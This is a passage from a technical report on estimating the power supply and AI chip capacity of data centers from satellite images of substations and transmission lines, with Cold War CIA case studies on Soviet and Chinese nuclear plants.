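| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Free, every 5 days | 1 | Clearings, wide corridors, large yards |
| Planet's small satellites | 3 m | Paid, nearly daily | 3 | Buildings, roads, stages of construction |
| US government aerial photographs | 0.6 to 1 m | Free, every few years, US only | 10 to 17 | Larger transformers and steel frames |
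| Commercial satellites | 0.5 m | Paid, to order | 20 | Transformers, gantries, busbars |
| Best commercial satellites | 0.3 m | Paid, to order | 33 | Radiators, closely spaced units |

Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At $15, images of a 2 km wide strip along a 100 km line would cost $3,000, and images of a 5 by 5 km square around the end of the line would cost $375. At $300, they would cost $60,000 and $7,500. Covering one million square kilometers would cost $15 million even at the lowest price, and the analyst would have to buy new images to see any changes. Epoch AI uses the SkyWatch marketplace to buy existing images and order new ones. Several satellites can usually photograph a site within days of an order, but a cloudy season can delay a usable image by weeks.

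At 50 cm resolution, an American substation looks like a flat gray lot with thin steel structures. The Federation of American Scientists advises looking for gantries (the steel frames that hold up the incoming wires), busbars, and box-shaped transformers. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, three substations fit this description, and the local utility had already marked two of them on a Google Earth image.

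Even careful people misidentify substation equipment. Bor and colleagues labeled 52,273 components at 1,313 American substations by hand, using Google Earth and Street View. When two experts reviewed a sample, they found that the labelers had sometimes marked three single-phase transformers as one three-phase unit and had confused transformers with reactors, which are coils that help control voltage. These mistakes would carry over into any estimate of capacity. Google Earth is also less sharp in rural areas, where many of the largest data centers are, than in cities.

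Sometimes a transmission line ends at a tower next to a small fenced compound, where the wires connect to underground cables. Overhead images can't show the buried cables, but the trench was open for a while during construction, so the analyst can search the Sentinel-2 archive for a narrow strip of disturbed soil along their route.

### Substations inside buildings

Substations that look like gray lots are largely an American pattern. In China, substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, and Epoch AI looks for the cables that come out of them. The Federation of American Scientists describes indoor substations in the UAE, where the building protects the equipment from the heat. Substations may also be indoors because of noise or because they use gas-insulated switchgear. In satellite images, the local utility's facility next to the Ajman data center appears as a white-roofed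 rectangle that could easily be mistaken for a warehouse.

The best clue is where the overhead lines end. The last tower is usually heavier than the others because the wires pull on it from only one side. The wires then drop to a gantry beside the building or to large insulators on its wall or roof. A warehouse might have a distribution line running to it, but it doesn't need two 220 kV circuits.

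Transformers give off a lot of heat, so many designs put the switchgear indoors and leave the transformers outside. The transformers then stand in a row along one wall of the building, in open-topped bays separated by fire walls. If the transformers are indoors too, the building needs large vents or fans, a wide door, and a road to it that can carry a load of a few hundred tonnes. These signs are not conclusive. A building with several incoming lines but no sign of transformers might contain only a switchyard.

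Satellite images taken during construction can show whether a building will house a substation, because the inside is visible before the roof goes on. Transformers need thick concrete bases with pits around them to catch leaking oil, and switchgear halls often have a basement for cables. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a similar approach for data halls, where the unfinished floor can indicate how many rows of computers the builder has planned.

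There is little time to photograph the inside of a building before its roof goes on. At Ajman, workers were still laying the data hall's foundations on April 3, 2025, and by November 13 the roof was well advanced. Free, sharp images exist for April 3 and three other dates before November 13. Ajman is a well-known site near a city, and a remote site might have no such images. A substation building is also much smaller than a data hall and may get its roof sooner. An analyst who sees new foundations at the end of a power line in a Sentinel-2 image should order a sharp image immediately, before knowing what the building is for.

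### How well software finds grid equipment

Software could do much of the first pass through the imagery. Researchers usually judge it by precision, the share of its detections that are real, and recall, the share of real objects it detects. They often combine the two into a score from 0 to 1 called average precision.

For free images, the main test is a dataset of more than 27,000 locations that the nonprofit TransitionZero assembled from Sentinel-2 and OpenStreetMap. Jindgar and Lindsay (2024), in *Improving satellite imagery segmentation using multiple Sentinel-2 revisits*, trained three types of model to outline the substations in it. They divided the area shared by the model's outline and the true one by the total area the two covered. The best model scored 0.58 with four images of each place and 0.55 with one. These scores measure how accurate the outlines are, not what share of the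 substations the models found. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) has since added the dataset to its standard tests for models that interpret satellite images.

Jindgar and Lindsay also ran their best model on 19,000 images without substations, and it falsely detected a substation in fewer than 5 percent of them. Each image covers only about 5 square kilometers, so a country of one million square kilometers would need about 192,000 images, and a 5 percent error rate would produce nearly 10,000 false detections. Most of the false detections in the test covered less than one hectare, while Smalling covers 22. Ignoring small detections would therefore remove most of the errors but could also discard compact indoor substations.

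Even if the software made no errors, it would detect every ordinary substation in the country. To find new substations, the analyst could run it on images from two years and keep the sites that it detects only in the later images.

With sharper images, software can pick out individual pieces of equipment. In *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping*, Bansal, Mody and colleagues (2025) trained 16 models using 1,389 labeled images of American substations. The best model had an average precision of 0.881 across four types of equipment. Transformers, which matter most for estimating power, were the hardest to detect, with a mean score of 0.347 across all the models. The test set contained only 61 transformers, so their scores are uncertain.

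The results were poorer when Bansal and colleagues ran a faster model, which had scored 0.623, on government aerial photographs of about 11,000 substations. It found an average of 0.86 transformers per site, and none at half or more of the sites. Some sites may have been switchyards without transformers, but the model probably missed a great many transformers. Bor and colleagues counted about six per site by hand, though they looked only at substations of 230 kV and above. Part of the problem may be that each photograph covered a square 150 meters wide, while Smalling would be about 470 meters wide if it were square.

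GridTracer, which Huang and colleagues developed at Duke University, maps towers and lines. They labeled 263 square kilometers of 30 cm images from Arizona, Kansas and New Zealand, containing about 3,400 towers and poles. One model finds the towers, and another gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a power line. For every pair of towers less than 600 meters apart, the software averages the probabilities along the straight path between them and records a connection if the average is at least 0.2.

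GridTracer scored 0.61 for finding towers. On a sample of the same images, it scored 0.59 and people scored 0.86. For the whole network of towers and connections, precision and recall were both around 63 percent. A missed tower usually breaks the mapped line on both sides, so an analyst would often have to fill the gaps by eye. Much of the dataset is small distribution poles, so the software might do better on large transmission towers alone.

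Huang and colleagues trained the software on two of the regions and tested it on the third, which is the most relevant test for a closed country. The score for towers fell from 0.61 to 0.09. In New Zealand it was 0.05, which is useless in practice. Detection models have improved since 2021, but high scores within one country don't show that they would work in another. For instance, the best model in the study by Bansal and colleagues was trained only on American substations and might fail on the indoor ones common in China and the Gulf.

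An analyst would first need to label some local examples, perhaps from the part of the country's grid that OpenStreetMap already covers. Examples from elsewhere also help, since GridTracer did better when trained on all three regions (0.61) than on each region separately (0.57). Another option is to have people trace the lines with help from software, as the mapping company Development Seed did for high-voltage lines in a project with the World Bank. Huang and colleagues consider this too expensive for large areas or frequent updates. To find a few very large sites, though, people would need to trace only the new high-voltage lines, a much smaller job than mapping a whole grid.

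## Estimating megawatts from the equipment in a substation

An analyst with a sharp image of a substation can estimate how much power it could deliver. The main estimate comes from counting the transformers, working out the rating of each and allowing for the loss of one. The incoming lines set an upper limit, since a substation can't pass on more power than it receives. Both steps are easier once the analyst knows the voltage.

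### Working out the voltage

The conductors in an open-air substation are bare, so they must be far enough apart to keep current from jumping between them, and higher voltages need wider gaps. The engineering society IEEE (2020) recommends clearances for open-air substations from 1 to 800 kV, and utilities have similar rules. In Houston, CenterPoint Energy's *Specification for Customer-Owned Substation Design* (2026) sets minimum gaps between neighboring busbars of 2.4 meters at 138 kV and 4.4 meters at 345 kV. Where a line enters the substation, its wires must be 3.7 meters apart at 138 kV and 6.1 meters apart at 345 kV.

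In a 30 cm image those busbar gaps are about 8 and 15 pixels wide, so an analyst is unlikely to confuse them. Neighboring voltages such as 115 and 138 kV are much harder to separate, but most countries use only a few transmission voltages, which narrows the options. The IEEE guide also covers reduced clearances, which a designer might use on a cramped site, so a narrow gap is weaker evidence of a low voltage than a wide gap is of a high one. The spacing rules don't apply to gas-insulated switchgear.

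The height of the steel frame that holds the incoming wires is another clue to their voltage. CenterPoint Energy requires the wires to attach at least 12 meters above the ground at 138 kV and at least 23 meters at 345 kV. An analyst can calculate the frame's height by multiplying the length of its shadow by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. When the sun is at 45 degrees, the shadow is as long as the frame is tall.

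Insulators, the strings of glass or porcelain discs that hold the wires away from the steel, also get longer as the voltage rises. *Identifying the voltage level*, from Finland's grid operator Fingrid, gives lengths of about 1, 2 and 4 meters for the company's 110, 220 and 400 kV lines. Most insulators hang straight down and are nearly invisible from above, but at the last tower before a substation they lie almost in line with the wires. A 4-meter string there would be about 13 pixels long in an image with 30 cm pixels but only about one pixel wide, so it might still be hard to see.

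The analyst can count the discs in a photograph taken from the ground. The table gives typical disc counts from the University of Utah's *Transmission Line notes*, a handout for engineering students. Each circuit has three phases, and at high voltages each phase is usually a bundle of several wires held apart by spacers.

| Line voltage | Insulator discs in a string | Wires per phase |
|---|---|---|
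| 138 kV | 7–10 | 1 |
| 230 kV | 11–17 | 1–2 |
| 345 kV | 16–21 | 2–3 |
| 500 kV | 24–27 | 3–4 |
| 765 kV | 30–35 | 4 |

The ranges overlap a little, so a string of 17 discs could belong to a 230 or 345 kV line. Many newer insulators are made of polymer instead of porcelain or glass, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. The analyst has to estimate the voltage from the length of those insulators.

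A tower's height is a poor guide to its line's voltage. The California Public Utilities Commission gives a height of 110 to 200 feet for a steel tower carrying two 220 kV circuits and 80 to 200 feet for one carrying a single 500 kV circuit. The wires on a tower do show the number of circuits. Three wires or bundles make one circuit and six make two, ignoring the thin wires at the top that protect against lightning. Utilities also sometimes build a line for a higher voltage than they use at first, and the dimensions of such a line would suggest too high a voltage.

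### Counting transformers

A three-phase transformer handles all three phases of a circuit in one tank. At the highest voltages, or where a single large tank would be too heavy to transport, utilities often use a bank of three single-phase transformers instead. A three-phase unit has three bushings (the tall insulators through which conductors enter the tank) on its high-voltage side, while a single-phase unit has one. Single-phase tanks usually stand in groups of three with fire walls between them, sometimes with a fourth as a spare.

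Confusing single-phase and three-phase tanks, as the labelers for Bor and colleagues sometimes did, can badly distort the estimate of firm capacity. Suppose an image shows six tanks and the analyst correctly puts each at 150 MVA, for a total of 900 MVA. If the tanks are three-phase, losing one leaves a firm capacity of 750 MVA. If they are single-phase, they form two banks of 450 MVA each, and a failure in one tank disables its whole bank, leaving only 450 MVA until the utility connects a spare.

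Some of the large tanks in a substation may not be transformers. Reactors look very similar, but they have no lower-voltage side, so no second set of conductors leads away toward the buildings. Small transformers that power the substation's own lights and controls don't count toward the estimate either.

Counting the circuit breakers helps check the number of transformers, because each large transformer normally has its own connection to the busbars. Many substations use a ring bus, in which the breakers form a closed loop and one line or transformer connects between each pair of neighboring breakers, so the number of breakers equals the number of connections. CenterPoint Energy allows at most six breakers in a ring at 138 kV, so a full ring with two incoming lines has room for four transformers.

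Larger substations tend to use a layout called breaker-and-a-half, in which each row of three breakers serves two connections. Draft design rules from PJM (2017) require at least a ring for three to six connections above 200 kV, and breaker-and-a-half for seven or more. The ratio of breakers to connections can help even before a substation is built. Dominion's entry for Atlas lists nine breakers and no transformers. If Dominion arranges the breakers in three rows of three, they will serve six connections. Three of those are for incoming lines, which leaves at most three to feed the data center.

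The layout also roughly indicates size. At 138 kV, CenterPoint Energy lets a customer use a simpler connection without a ring only if the substation has no more than two transformers and less than 75 MW of load. A Houston site with the simpler connection should therefore be fairly small. A ring is weaker evidence of size, since small customers may choose one too.

### Estimating each transformer's rating

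A transformer's rating is on a metal plate that is illegible in satellite images. The best substitute is a published rating for a similar unit, ideally one the same utility owns, because utilities tend to buy a few standard models. Dominion's slide for the Hibie Street substation lists its transformer at 84 MVA. Once the substation is complete, an analyst could measure that transformer in an image and look for matching ones elsewhere in Virginia.

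The Federation of American Scientists applied the same reasoning to a whole substation at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had labeled one substation as 150 MW. Another was about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's announcement.

Dividing a substation's known capacity by its number of transformers also gives a reference for estimating transformer size at other sites. Abilene has a 12.5-acre, 345 kV substation with a capacity of 1 GW, according to *Abilene Data Center Development*, a page from Mortenson, the contractor that built the substation. It has five main transformers and a spare that is kept in service. If the spare is one of the five, the other four each have to carry 250 MW, or 263 MVA at a power factor of 0.95. If it is a sixth unit, the five carry 200 MW each, or 211 MVA. An analyst who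 saw similar transformers at another 345 kV site could reasonably start from 200 to 260 MVA each.

Where no identical unit is available, the analyst can scale from one of a different size. The voltage that each turn of a winding can handle is proportional to the cross-section of the iron core, and the current is proportional to the cross-section of the copper. Both areas grow with the square of the transformer's length, so if its proportions stay the same,

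S ∝ L⁴

where S is the rating and L is the length. If a 10-meter transformer has a rating of 100 MVA, a similar one 11 meters long would have about 146 MVA, and one 9 meters long about 66 MVA. A measuring error of 10 percent can therefore change the rating by nearly half. At 50 cm resolution, a single pixel is 5 percent of a 10-meter transformer's length and about 20 percent of its rating.

This comparison only works between transformers of the same voltage and a similar design. Higher voltages need thicker insulation, which makes the tank bigger without adding capacity. The analyst should also measure the tank without its radiators, since manufacturers attach them in different places.

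Radiators are a clue to a transformer's rating, separate from the size of its tank. A transformer's heat output grows roughly with its volume, but the surface area of its tank grows more slowly, so a larger unit needs proportionally more cooling. If two tanks look about the same size and one has twice as many radiators and fans, that transformer probably has the higher rating.

### How much the lines can carry

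To get the most a circuit can deliver in megawatts, the analyst multiplies its apparent power by the power factor:

P = √3 × V × I × power factor

At 345 kV, 2,000 amperes and a power factor of 0.95, this gives about 1,135 MW. PJM's draft rules set minimum ratings for the equipment at the end of a line of 2,000 amperes at 69 to 345 kV, 3,000 at 500 kV and 4,000 at 765 kV. PJM's *Substation Bus Configurations & Substation Design Recommendations* lists the same figures for 115 to 500 kV, but as typical values.

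A line may carry less than this, especially if it is long. The third column of the table applies the formula to PJM's currents, and the last three columns give the University of Utah's limits for typical lines of different lengths.

| Line voltage | PJM's minimum current | Power at that current | Line under 80 km | 80 to 240 km | Over 240 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 kV | 2,000 A | 757 MW | 420 MW | 245 MW | 140 MW |
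| 345 kV | 2,000 A | 1,135 MW | 1,230 MW | 718 MW | 410 MW |
| 500 kV | 3,000 A | 2,468 MW | 3,000 MW | 1,750 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 765 kV | 4,000 A | 5,035 MW | 6,750 MW | 3,938 MW | 2,250 MW |

Heat limits how much current a short line can carry. A common aluminum and steel conductor called Cardinal can carry 990 amperes, so a bundle of two at 345 kV can carry about 2,000. A typical 230 kV line has one conductor per phase and can carry little more than half of what PJM's terminal equipment (the equipment at the ends of the line) could handle. At 500 kV, the terminal equipment may have the lower limit. *Leveraging Existing Infrastructure* (2021), from the electricity research institute EPRI, notes that terminal equipment can limit the flow instead of the line. The analyst should use the lower of the two limits.

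A mistake about a line's voltage throws off the megawatt estimate by more than the formula suggests, because higher-voltage lines also tend to have more or thicker wires. At equal current, a 345 kV line carries 1.5 times as much power as a 230 kV line. In practice, it carries about as much as three 230 kV lines or ten 115 kV lines, according to Nebraska Public Power District's *Line Capabilities*.

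Long lines carry less because of reactance, the opposition that alternating current meets from the wires' own magnetic field. Reactance grows with length. Between about 80 and 240 km, it lowers the voltage at the far end, and the University of Utah's limits keep that drop below 5 percent. On longer lines the problem is stability. Ignoring losses, and with the same voltage at both ends, the power on a line is

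P = V² × sin δ / X

where X is the total reactance and δ is the angle by which the voltage at the receiving end lags behind the sending end. If δ grows too large, the two ends can fall out of step, so the notes recommend keeping it below 30 degrees. A typical 345 kV line has a reactance of 0.376 ohms per kilometer, or 113 ohms over 300 km. At 30 degrees it could carry about 528 MW, less than half of what its wires could stand. Doubling the length would halve the power again.

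The relevant length is the distance to a strong source, such as a power station or a major substation. A half-mile connection to the middle of a long, weak line has the long line's limits. In Louisiana, the two 30-mile lines to Meta's campus are short enough that heat limits their capacity. The 150-mile line that Entergy proposes for the expansion falls on the boundary between the two longer classes, so by these rules of thumb it would carry 1,000 to 1,750 MW. Utilities can raise such limits by adding capacitors, which cancel part of the reactance. Capacitors on a long line often stand on raised platforms, and an analyst who sees them should allow for a higher capacity.

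The ratings of breakers and busbars are a poor guide to how much power a customer uses. CenterPoint Energy requires ratings of 4,000 amperes at 138 kV and 5,000 amperes at 345 kV, and the latter would be enough for 2,838 MW. It sets these requirements so high because a customer's substation can become part of the wider grid and carry power for others.

Lines also need redundancy. Two 345 kV circuits at 2,000 amperes could deliver 2,270 MW together, but only 1,135 MW if one fails. CenterPoint Energy requires at least two lines to a customer's 345 kV substation. It also requires enough extra lines or busbars that a single failure cuts off less than 1 GW. A second, separate set of busbars may therefore indicate a site that draws more than 1 GW.

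### From transformers to chips

For n identical transformers, each with a rating of S, the two capacities in megawatts are

Installed capacity = n × S × power factor

Firm capacity = (n − 1) × S × power factor

If the transformers have different ratings, the analyst adds up the ratings and subtracts the largest to get the firm capacity. Three single-phase units make up one bank, so n is the number of banks and S is the combined rating of the three tanks in a bank. The firm capacity holds only if the lines can still deliver that much power after losing one circuit.

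A hypothetical substation has four 100 MVA three-phase transformers, two short 230 kV circuits, and an assumed power factor of 0.95. Its installed capacity is 4 × 100 × 0.95 = 380 MW, and its firm capacity is 3 × 100 × 0.95 = 285 MW. One 230 kV circuit can carry 420 MW according to the University of Utah's figures, so the lines are not the limit.

Dividing 285 MW by 1.3, the average ratio of facility power to IT power across Epoch AI's sites, leaves about 219 MW for the computers. At Abilene's 0.81 kW per H100-equivalent, that power would run about 271,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

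| Assumption | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 219 MW | 271,000 |
| Power factor of 0.90 or 0.99 | 208 or 228 MW | 256,000 or 282,000 |
| Facility power 1.4 or 1.2 times IT power | 204 or 238 MW | 251,000 or 293,000 |
| Operator runs all four transformers at full load | 292 MW | 361,000 |
| Fourth transformer is an unconnected spare | 146 MW | 180,000 |
| Transformer rating of 66 or 146 MVA | 145 or 320 MW | 179,000 or 395,000 |
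| All the chips are H100s | 219 MW | 151,000 |

The transformer rating affects the estimate most. An analyst who judged a 10-meter tank to be 9 or 11 meters long would get a rating of 66 or 146 MVA, and the higher result is 2.2 times the lower. The power factor hardly matters.

The type of chip comes second and affects only the last column. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for the building's other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 1.45 kW per chip. For chips from other makers, it multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to cover the server and that other equipment. An analyst studying a country with its own chips could do the same and then divide by the chip's performance in H100-equivalents.

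The errors can also compound. With 66 MVA transformers, a ratio of 1.4 and only H100s, the site would have about 93,000 H100-equivalents. With 146 MVA transformers, all four at full load, a ratio of 1.2 and chips like Abilene's, it would have 571,000. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but a sixfold range is a good reason not to quote a single number. If a document confirmed that the transformers were rated at 100 MVA, the range would shrink to between 140,000 and 391,000. Looking for a published rating is therefore probably a better use of time than refining any other part of the calculation.

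Even the lowest of these figures is almost twenty times the size of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart expect a state to use for evasion. The estimate is therefore good enough for deciding whether a site deserves a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a state of exceeding a precise limit.

Lines can also limit the firm capacity. Suppose the same substation had two 138 kV circuits, each with a single Cardinal conductor per phase. One circuit could carry only about 225 MW, less than the 285 MW that three transformers can deliver. The firm capacity would then be 225 MW, enough for about 173 MW of computers.

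### What spoils the estimate

Spare transformers are easy to miscount. Some are connected and share the load, as at Abilene, and the firm capacity formula already allows for them. Others sit on a pad with no conductors attached, kept to replace a unit that fails. An analyst who includes an unconnected spare in n will overestimate both installed and firm capacity. Checking that busbars or wires reach every unit helps avoid this error.

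Temporary transformers cause a similar problem. Three of Abilene's five main transformers were temporary because the permanent ones were not ready in time. Mortenson had energized the whole substation by March 10, 2026, and expected to finish replacing the three by October. An image from those months might show temporary and permanent units together, making the substation look larger than planned. Utilities also move transformers between sites. When Mortenson expanded the older 200 MW substation at Abilene in 2024, it brought in a transformer from a nearby substation.

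One transformer can have several ratings, depending on how many of its fans are running. A typical set is 60 MVA with the oil circulating on its own, 80 MVA with some of the fans running and 100 MVA with all of them. A document may give any of the three. Using 60 MVA in the example would cut the estimated IT power from 219 to 132 MW. Ratings are also based on a certain air temperature, so the same transformer can carry more in a cold winter and less in a desert summer.

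Builders often prepare space for equipment they will add later. A bay with a concrete base but no transformer adds no capacity yet, though it indicates how far the owner expects to expand. The analyst should make one estimate from the transformers in place and another that assumes every bay is full. The count is worth repeating with newer images, since Abilene's older substation gained its third bay about two years after construction began.

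On the largest campuses, power passes through two sets of substation transformers, so adding up the capacity of both sets would count the same power twice. At Meta's Louisiana campus, Smalling is the first stage and the six customer substations are the second. A load of 2 GW needs at least 2 GW of transformers at each stage, so the total would suggest 4 GW or more. The analyst should count only one stage, preferably the last before the buildings, because Smalling could also come to serve other customers. The small transformers beside each data hall are another stage and should also be left out. Gas turbines on the site have transformers too, but these raise the voltage of the turbines' output, and their capacity doesn't indicate how much power the grid can supply.

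If the transformers are under a roof and nobody photographed them during construction, the transmission lines may be the only equipment that can be measured. They give an upper limit on the site's power demand but no lower limit. For example, two short 345 kV circuits could reliably supply a site of up to about 1,135 MW, but a utility might run the same two circuits to a customer that needs only 200 MW.

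## How American analysts measured the power supply of Soviet atomic plants

Probably the best-documented attempt to measure a secret site's power supply from outside took place in 1958 and 1959. Charles Reeves, a CIA power engineer, wanted to know how much electricity three Soviet nuclear sites in the Urals were using. The Soviet government classified the region's power system, censored articles about it and severely restricted travel outside three cities. The main account is *The Decryption of a Picture*, by his colleague Lowenhaupt.

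The largest of the three sites, at Verkh-Neyvinsk, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter isotope, U-235, crosses slightly faster. The output of such a plant is proportional to the power it uses, so analysts could roughly estimate how much bomb material it made from the megawatts it drew. Kyshtym, farther south, made plutonium. The CIA did not know what the third site, near Nizhnyaya Tura, was for.

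CIA economists were working on the same problem by estimating how much electricity the region generated and subtracting what ordinary industry used. Reeves instead tried to work out how much power flowed to each site. CIA managers doubted that the two methods, even together, would give reliable figures.

### Reading the control room's wall

In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the July issue of *Ogonëk*, a Soviet illustrated magazine. It showed the office in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) that controlled the Urals grid. On the wall was a diagram of power stations, substations and lines, but only part of it was visible, and censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves had once controlled Boston's power supply from a similar room, but he did not know what the Soviet symbols meant, which way was north or how much of the region the diagram covered.

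Some panels on the wall had more kinds of symbols than others. Reeves thought these panels might represent power stations, and that the dots on the side away from the transmission lines might be generators. He first recognized the panel for the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm, because its line connections matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications also reported two 220 kV lines from Kama to South Substation, where they met a 220 kV line from the south. Reeves found the same pattern on the wall, which let him identify four more panels and determine that south was on the right.

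He could then compare the dots with what he knew about individual stations.

| Power station | Generators on the wall diagram | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| South Urals | 8 | A British delegation's visit in 1957 and a diagram in a Soviet journal |
| Mid-Urals | 5 | The same British delegation |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | 9 | A Soviet book that mentioned "turbogenerator No. 9" |
| Verkhniy Tagil | 5 | Brief references to 6 or 7 turbines |
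| Argayash | 7 | A report that it reached full capacity in 1957, with no count |

Two stations could have the same number of generators by chance, but they are much less likely to share both that number and the same set of line connections. Reeves concluded from the mismatch at Verkhniy Tagil that the photograph predated the last generators there, which dated it to between mid-1957 and July 1958.

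### Measuring lines that the photograph left out

The top edge of the photograph cut off the lines Reeves most needed, those from Nizhnyaya Tura to Verkh-Neyvinsk. Soviet technical journals had reported two 220 kV lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one reaching South Substation from the north. A 1958 book marking the 40th anniversary of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. When Reeves measured that distance along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura, it ended at Verkh-Neyvinsk, not Sverdlovsk. After applying the same check to other published lengths, he concluded that two lines ran to Verkh-Neyvinsk and only one continued south. He also inferred that Verkh-Neyvinsk had a 220 kV substation from a copy of the photograph that showed slightly more at the top.

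Photographs from unmanned balloons that the United States had let drift across the Soviet Union provided more evidence. Reeves could not place South Substation to within 20 miles, and at one point he considered that the name might be a cover for the substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk. A balloon photograph showed the clearing for the Kama lines much farther south than he expected, which put South Substation well south of Sverdlovsk. On another stretch, the width of the gap in the trees suggested two 110 kV lines.

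Another balloon, recovered from the water in Iceland, had photographed the 220 kV corridor from Nizhnyaya Tura. The corridor bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, which Reeves and Lowenhaupt took as proof that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed only to supply the two atomic sites. A former engineer at the station later confirmed that it was built because of the two sites, according to *История становления и развития уральской энергосистемы в 1920–1950-е гг.* (Липовцева, Михеев and colleagues, 2017), a Russian history of the region's grid.

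The job took about eight months. Reeves recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and perhaps 25 local photographs. The magazine picture gave him a framework, but he could not have read it without this other material.

### From lines and generators to megawatts

The dots on the substation panels could have been either transformers or switches. Reeves decided they were switches, and the number of switches is a poor guide to how much power a substation handles. He therefore used the output of the power stations and the lines connected to them to calculate the flows, rather than adding up the transformers at each atomic site.

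He concluded that three 220 kV lines and seven 110 kV lines supplied Verkh-Neyvinsk. By the rules of thumb for modern American lines of similar voltage, those lines could carry roughly 1,600 to 2,100 MW, depending on their length. An estimate based only on the lines would therefore have been much too high. Some of that capacity was probably spare, and one of the 220 kV lines also connected Verkh-Neyvinsk to the grid farther south.

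The capacity of the power stations set a tighter limit. Lowenhaupt does not give Reeves's arithmetic, but a later figure shows how it might have worked for one part of the supply. *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (National Photographic Interpretation Center, 1961) puts the Nizhnyaya Tura station at 550 MW. If the neighboring atomic site used 100 MW, about 450 MW would remain for Verkh-Neyvinsk. Two 102-mile, 220 kV lines could carry about 490 MW by the same rules of thumb, so the two estimates are fairly close.

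Reeves gave his results in April 1959. In July a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites.

| Site | Reeves's estimate | Range | What the U-2 photographs showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW ± 15% | 850–1,150 MW | The estimate was about 10 percent high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW ± 30% | 105–195 MW | Nothing, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | No lower limit | The substations were as he had expected |

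An estimate 10 percent too high implies a true figure of about 910 MW, well within Reeves's range. The photographs also confirmed that the dots were switches. The result was impressive, but the check was another estimate by American analysts, not a Soviet meter reading. The Russian history repeats Reeves's figures, so it is not an independent check.

The economists had a real gap to look for. A 1946 decree ordered the power ministry to supply the atomic program in full and without interruption, and other factories went short. In the first half of 1947, a large aluminum plant in the Urals received 34 million kilowatt-hours less than it needed. A local party secretary, who apparently knew little or nothing about the atomic program, remarked that the area seemed to have enough power stations but not enough electricity.

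### The 1961 search for unexplained demand

Reeves had started from sites the CIA already knew about. In 1961 the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which analyzed aerial and satellite photographs for American intelligence, conducted a study that was closer to a search for undeclared sites. It estimated that the Urals had 6,500 MW of generating capacity, with another 3,500 to 4,000 MW planned or under construction. The center had been asked whether significant new industries between Sverdlovsk and Verkhniy Ufaley might explain so much power.

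The search found none, but it covered only the cloud-free parts of the area. Between Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk, where Verkhniy Ufaley lies, the satellite photographs showed the ground only through a few gaps in the cloud, and the whole stretch from Nizhnyaya Tura to Verkh-Neyvinsk was covered. This is therefore weak evidence that nothing was there.

The most suggestive find was near Arti, a town southwest of Sverdlovsk. Two clearings, probably for 110 kV lines, ran from different substations into an area hidden by cloud. The area's edges were cloud-free, and the analysts saw no other lines leaving it. Maps showed no industry that would need such a supply. The National Photographic Interpretation Center had limited information about a possible chemical plant, but suggested that the power might have a purpose that did not appear in its sources.

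There seems to be no public record of what the lines served. They may have supplied a secret plant, but running two lines from different substations would also make sense for an ordinary factory or town that needed a backup. At roughly 120 MW per line, the supply was too small for another Verkh-Neyvinsk, but it could run a data center with tens of thousands of modern AI chips, so an analyst today would have good reason to order another image. The old photographs may also contain more useful detail, since Karpachevskiy (2021), in *Keyhole_network_identification*, mapped individual pylons from declassified American satellite images, including some on 35 and 110 kV lines.

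The analysts also found a conflict between the photographs and a Soviet publication, which described a newly completed substation at Nizhniy Tagil as one of the largest in the country, receiving power from a hydroelectric station on the Volga. They could find no new high-voltage line leading to the substation in the cloud-free areas of the photographs. They thought a short connection to the existing 220 kV lines might explain this, but haze hid the equipment inside the fence.

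### Misjudging China's plant at Lanzhou

American analysts did worse with China's first enrichment plant, at Lanzhou. Photographs from September 1959 showed a nearly finished building with no power supply. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, a July 1963 American intelligence estimate in Foreign Relations of the United States, describes later photographs. They showed two transmission lines, one apparently complete, connecting the plant to a power station in the city. The plant now had a substation, but only two of a probable 38 transformers stood beside the main building.

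The analysts estimated that about 100 MW could reach the Lanzhou plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex*. They based this on the substation's transformers and the spare output of the city's power station. The figure was also consistent with the size of the cooling towers and the building. But they thought making weapons-grade uranium would take at least twice the floor area, so they estimated in July 1963 that production would begin no earlier than 1966, and more likely in 1968 or 1969.

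China tested its first nuclear weapon on October 16, 1964, and the debris showed that it contained U-235. *The Chinese Test* (Hughes, 1964), a State Department memo written two weeks later, explains that analysts had seen the Lanzhou plant again in September 1963. It looked complete, but they judged that it was not operating. According to the National Security Archive, the uranium had in fact come from that plant.

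The analysts misjudged what the building could produce and when it started. Their power estimate does not seem to have been the main mistake. Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* adds that an early error in measuring the main hall made estimates of Chinese enrichment uncertain for decades.

The transformer count was also out of date within months. An encyclopedia entry, *Lanzhou uranium enrichment plant*, dates the first highly enriched uranium to January 1964. If that is right, the plant went from two transformers to weapons-grade production in about seven months. Empty transformer bays at a data center therefore do not necessarily mean that it is years from operating.

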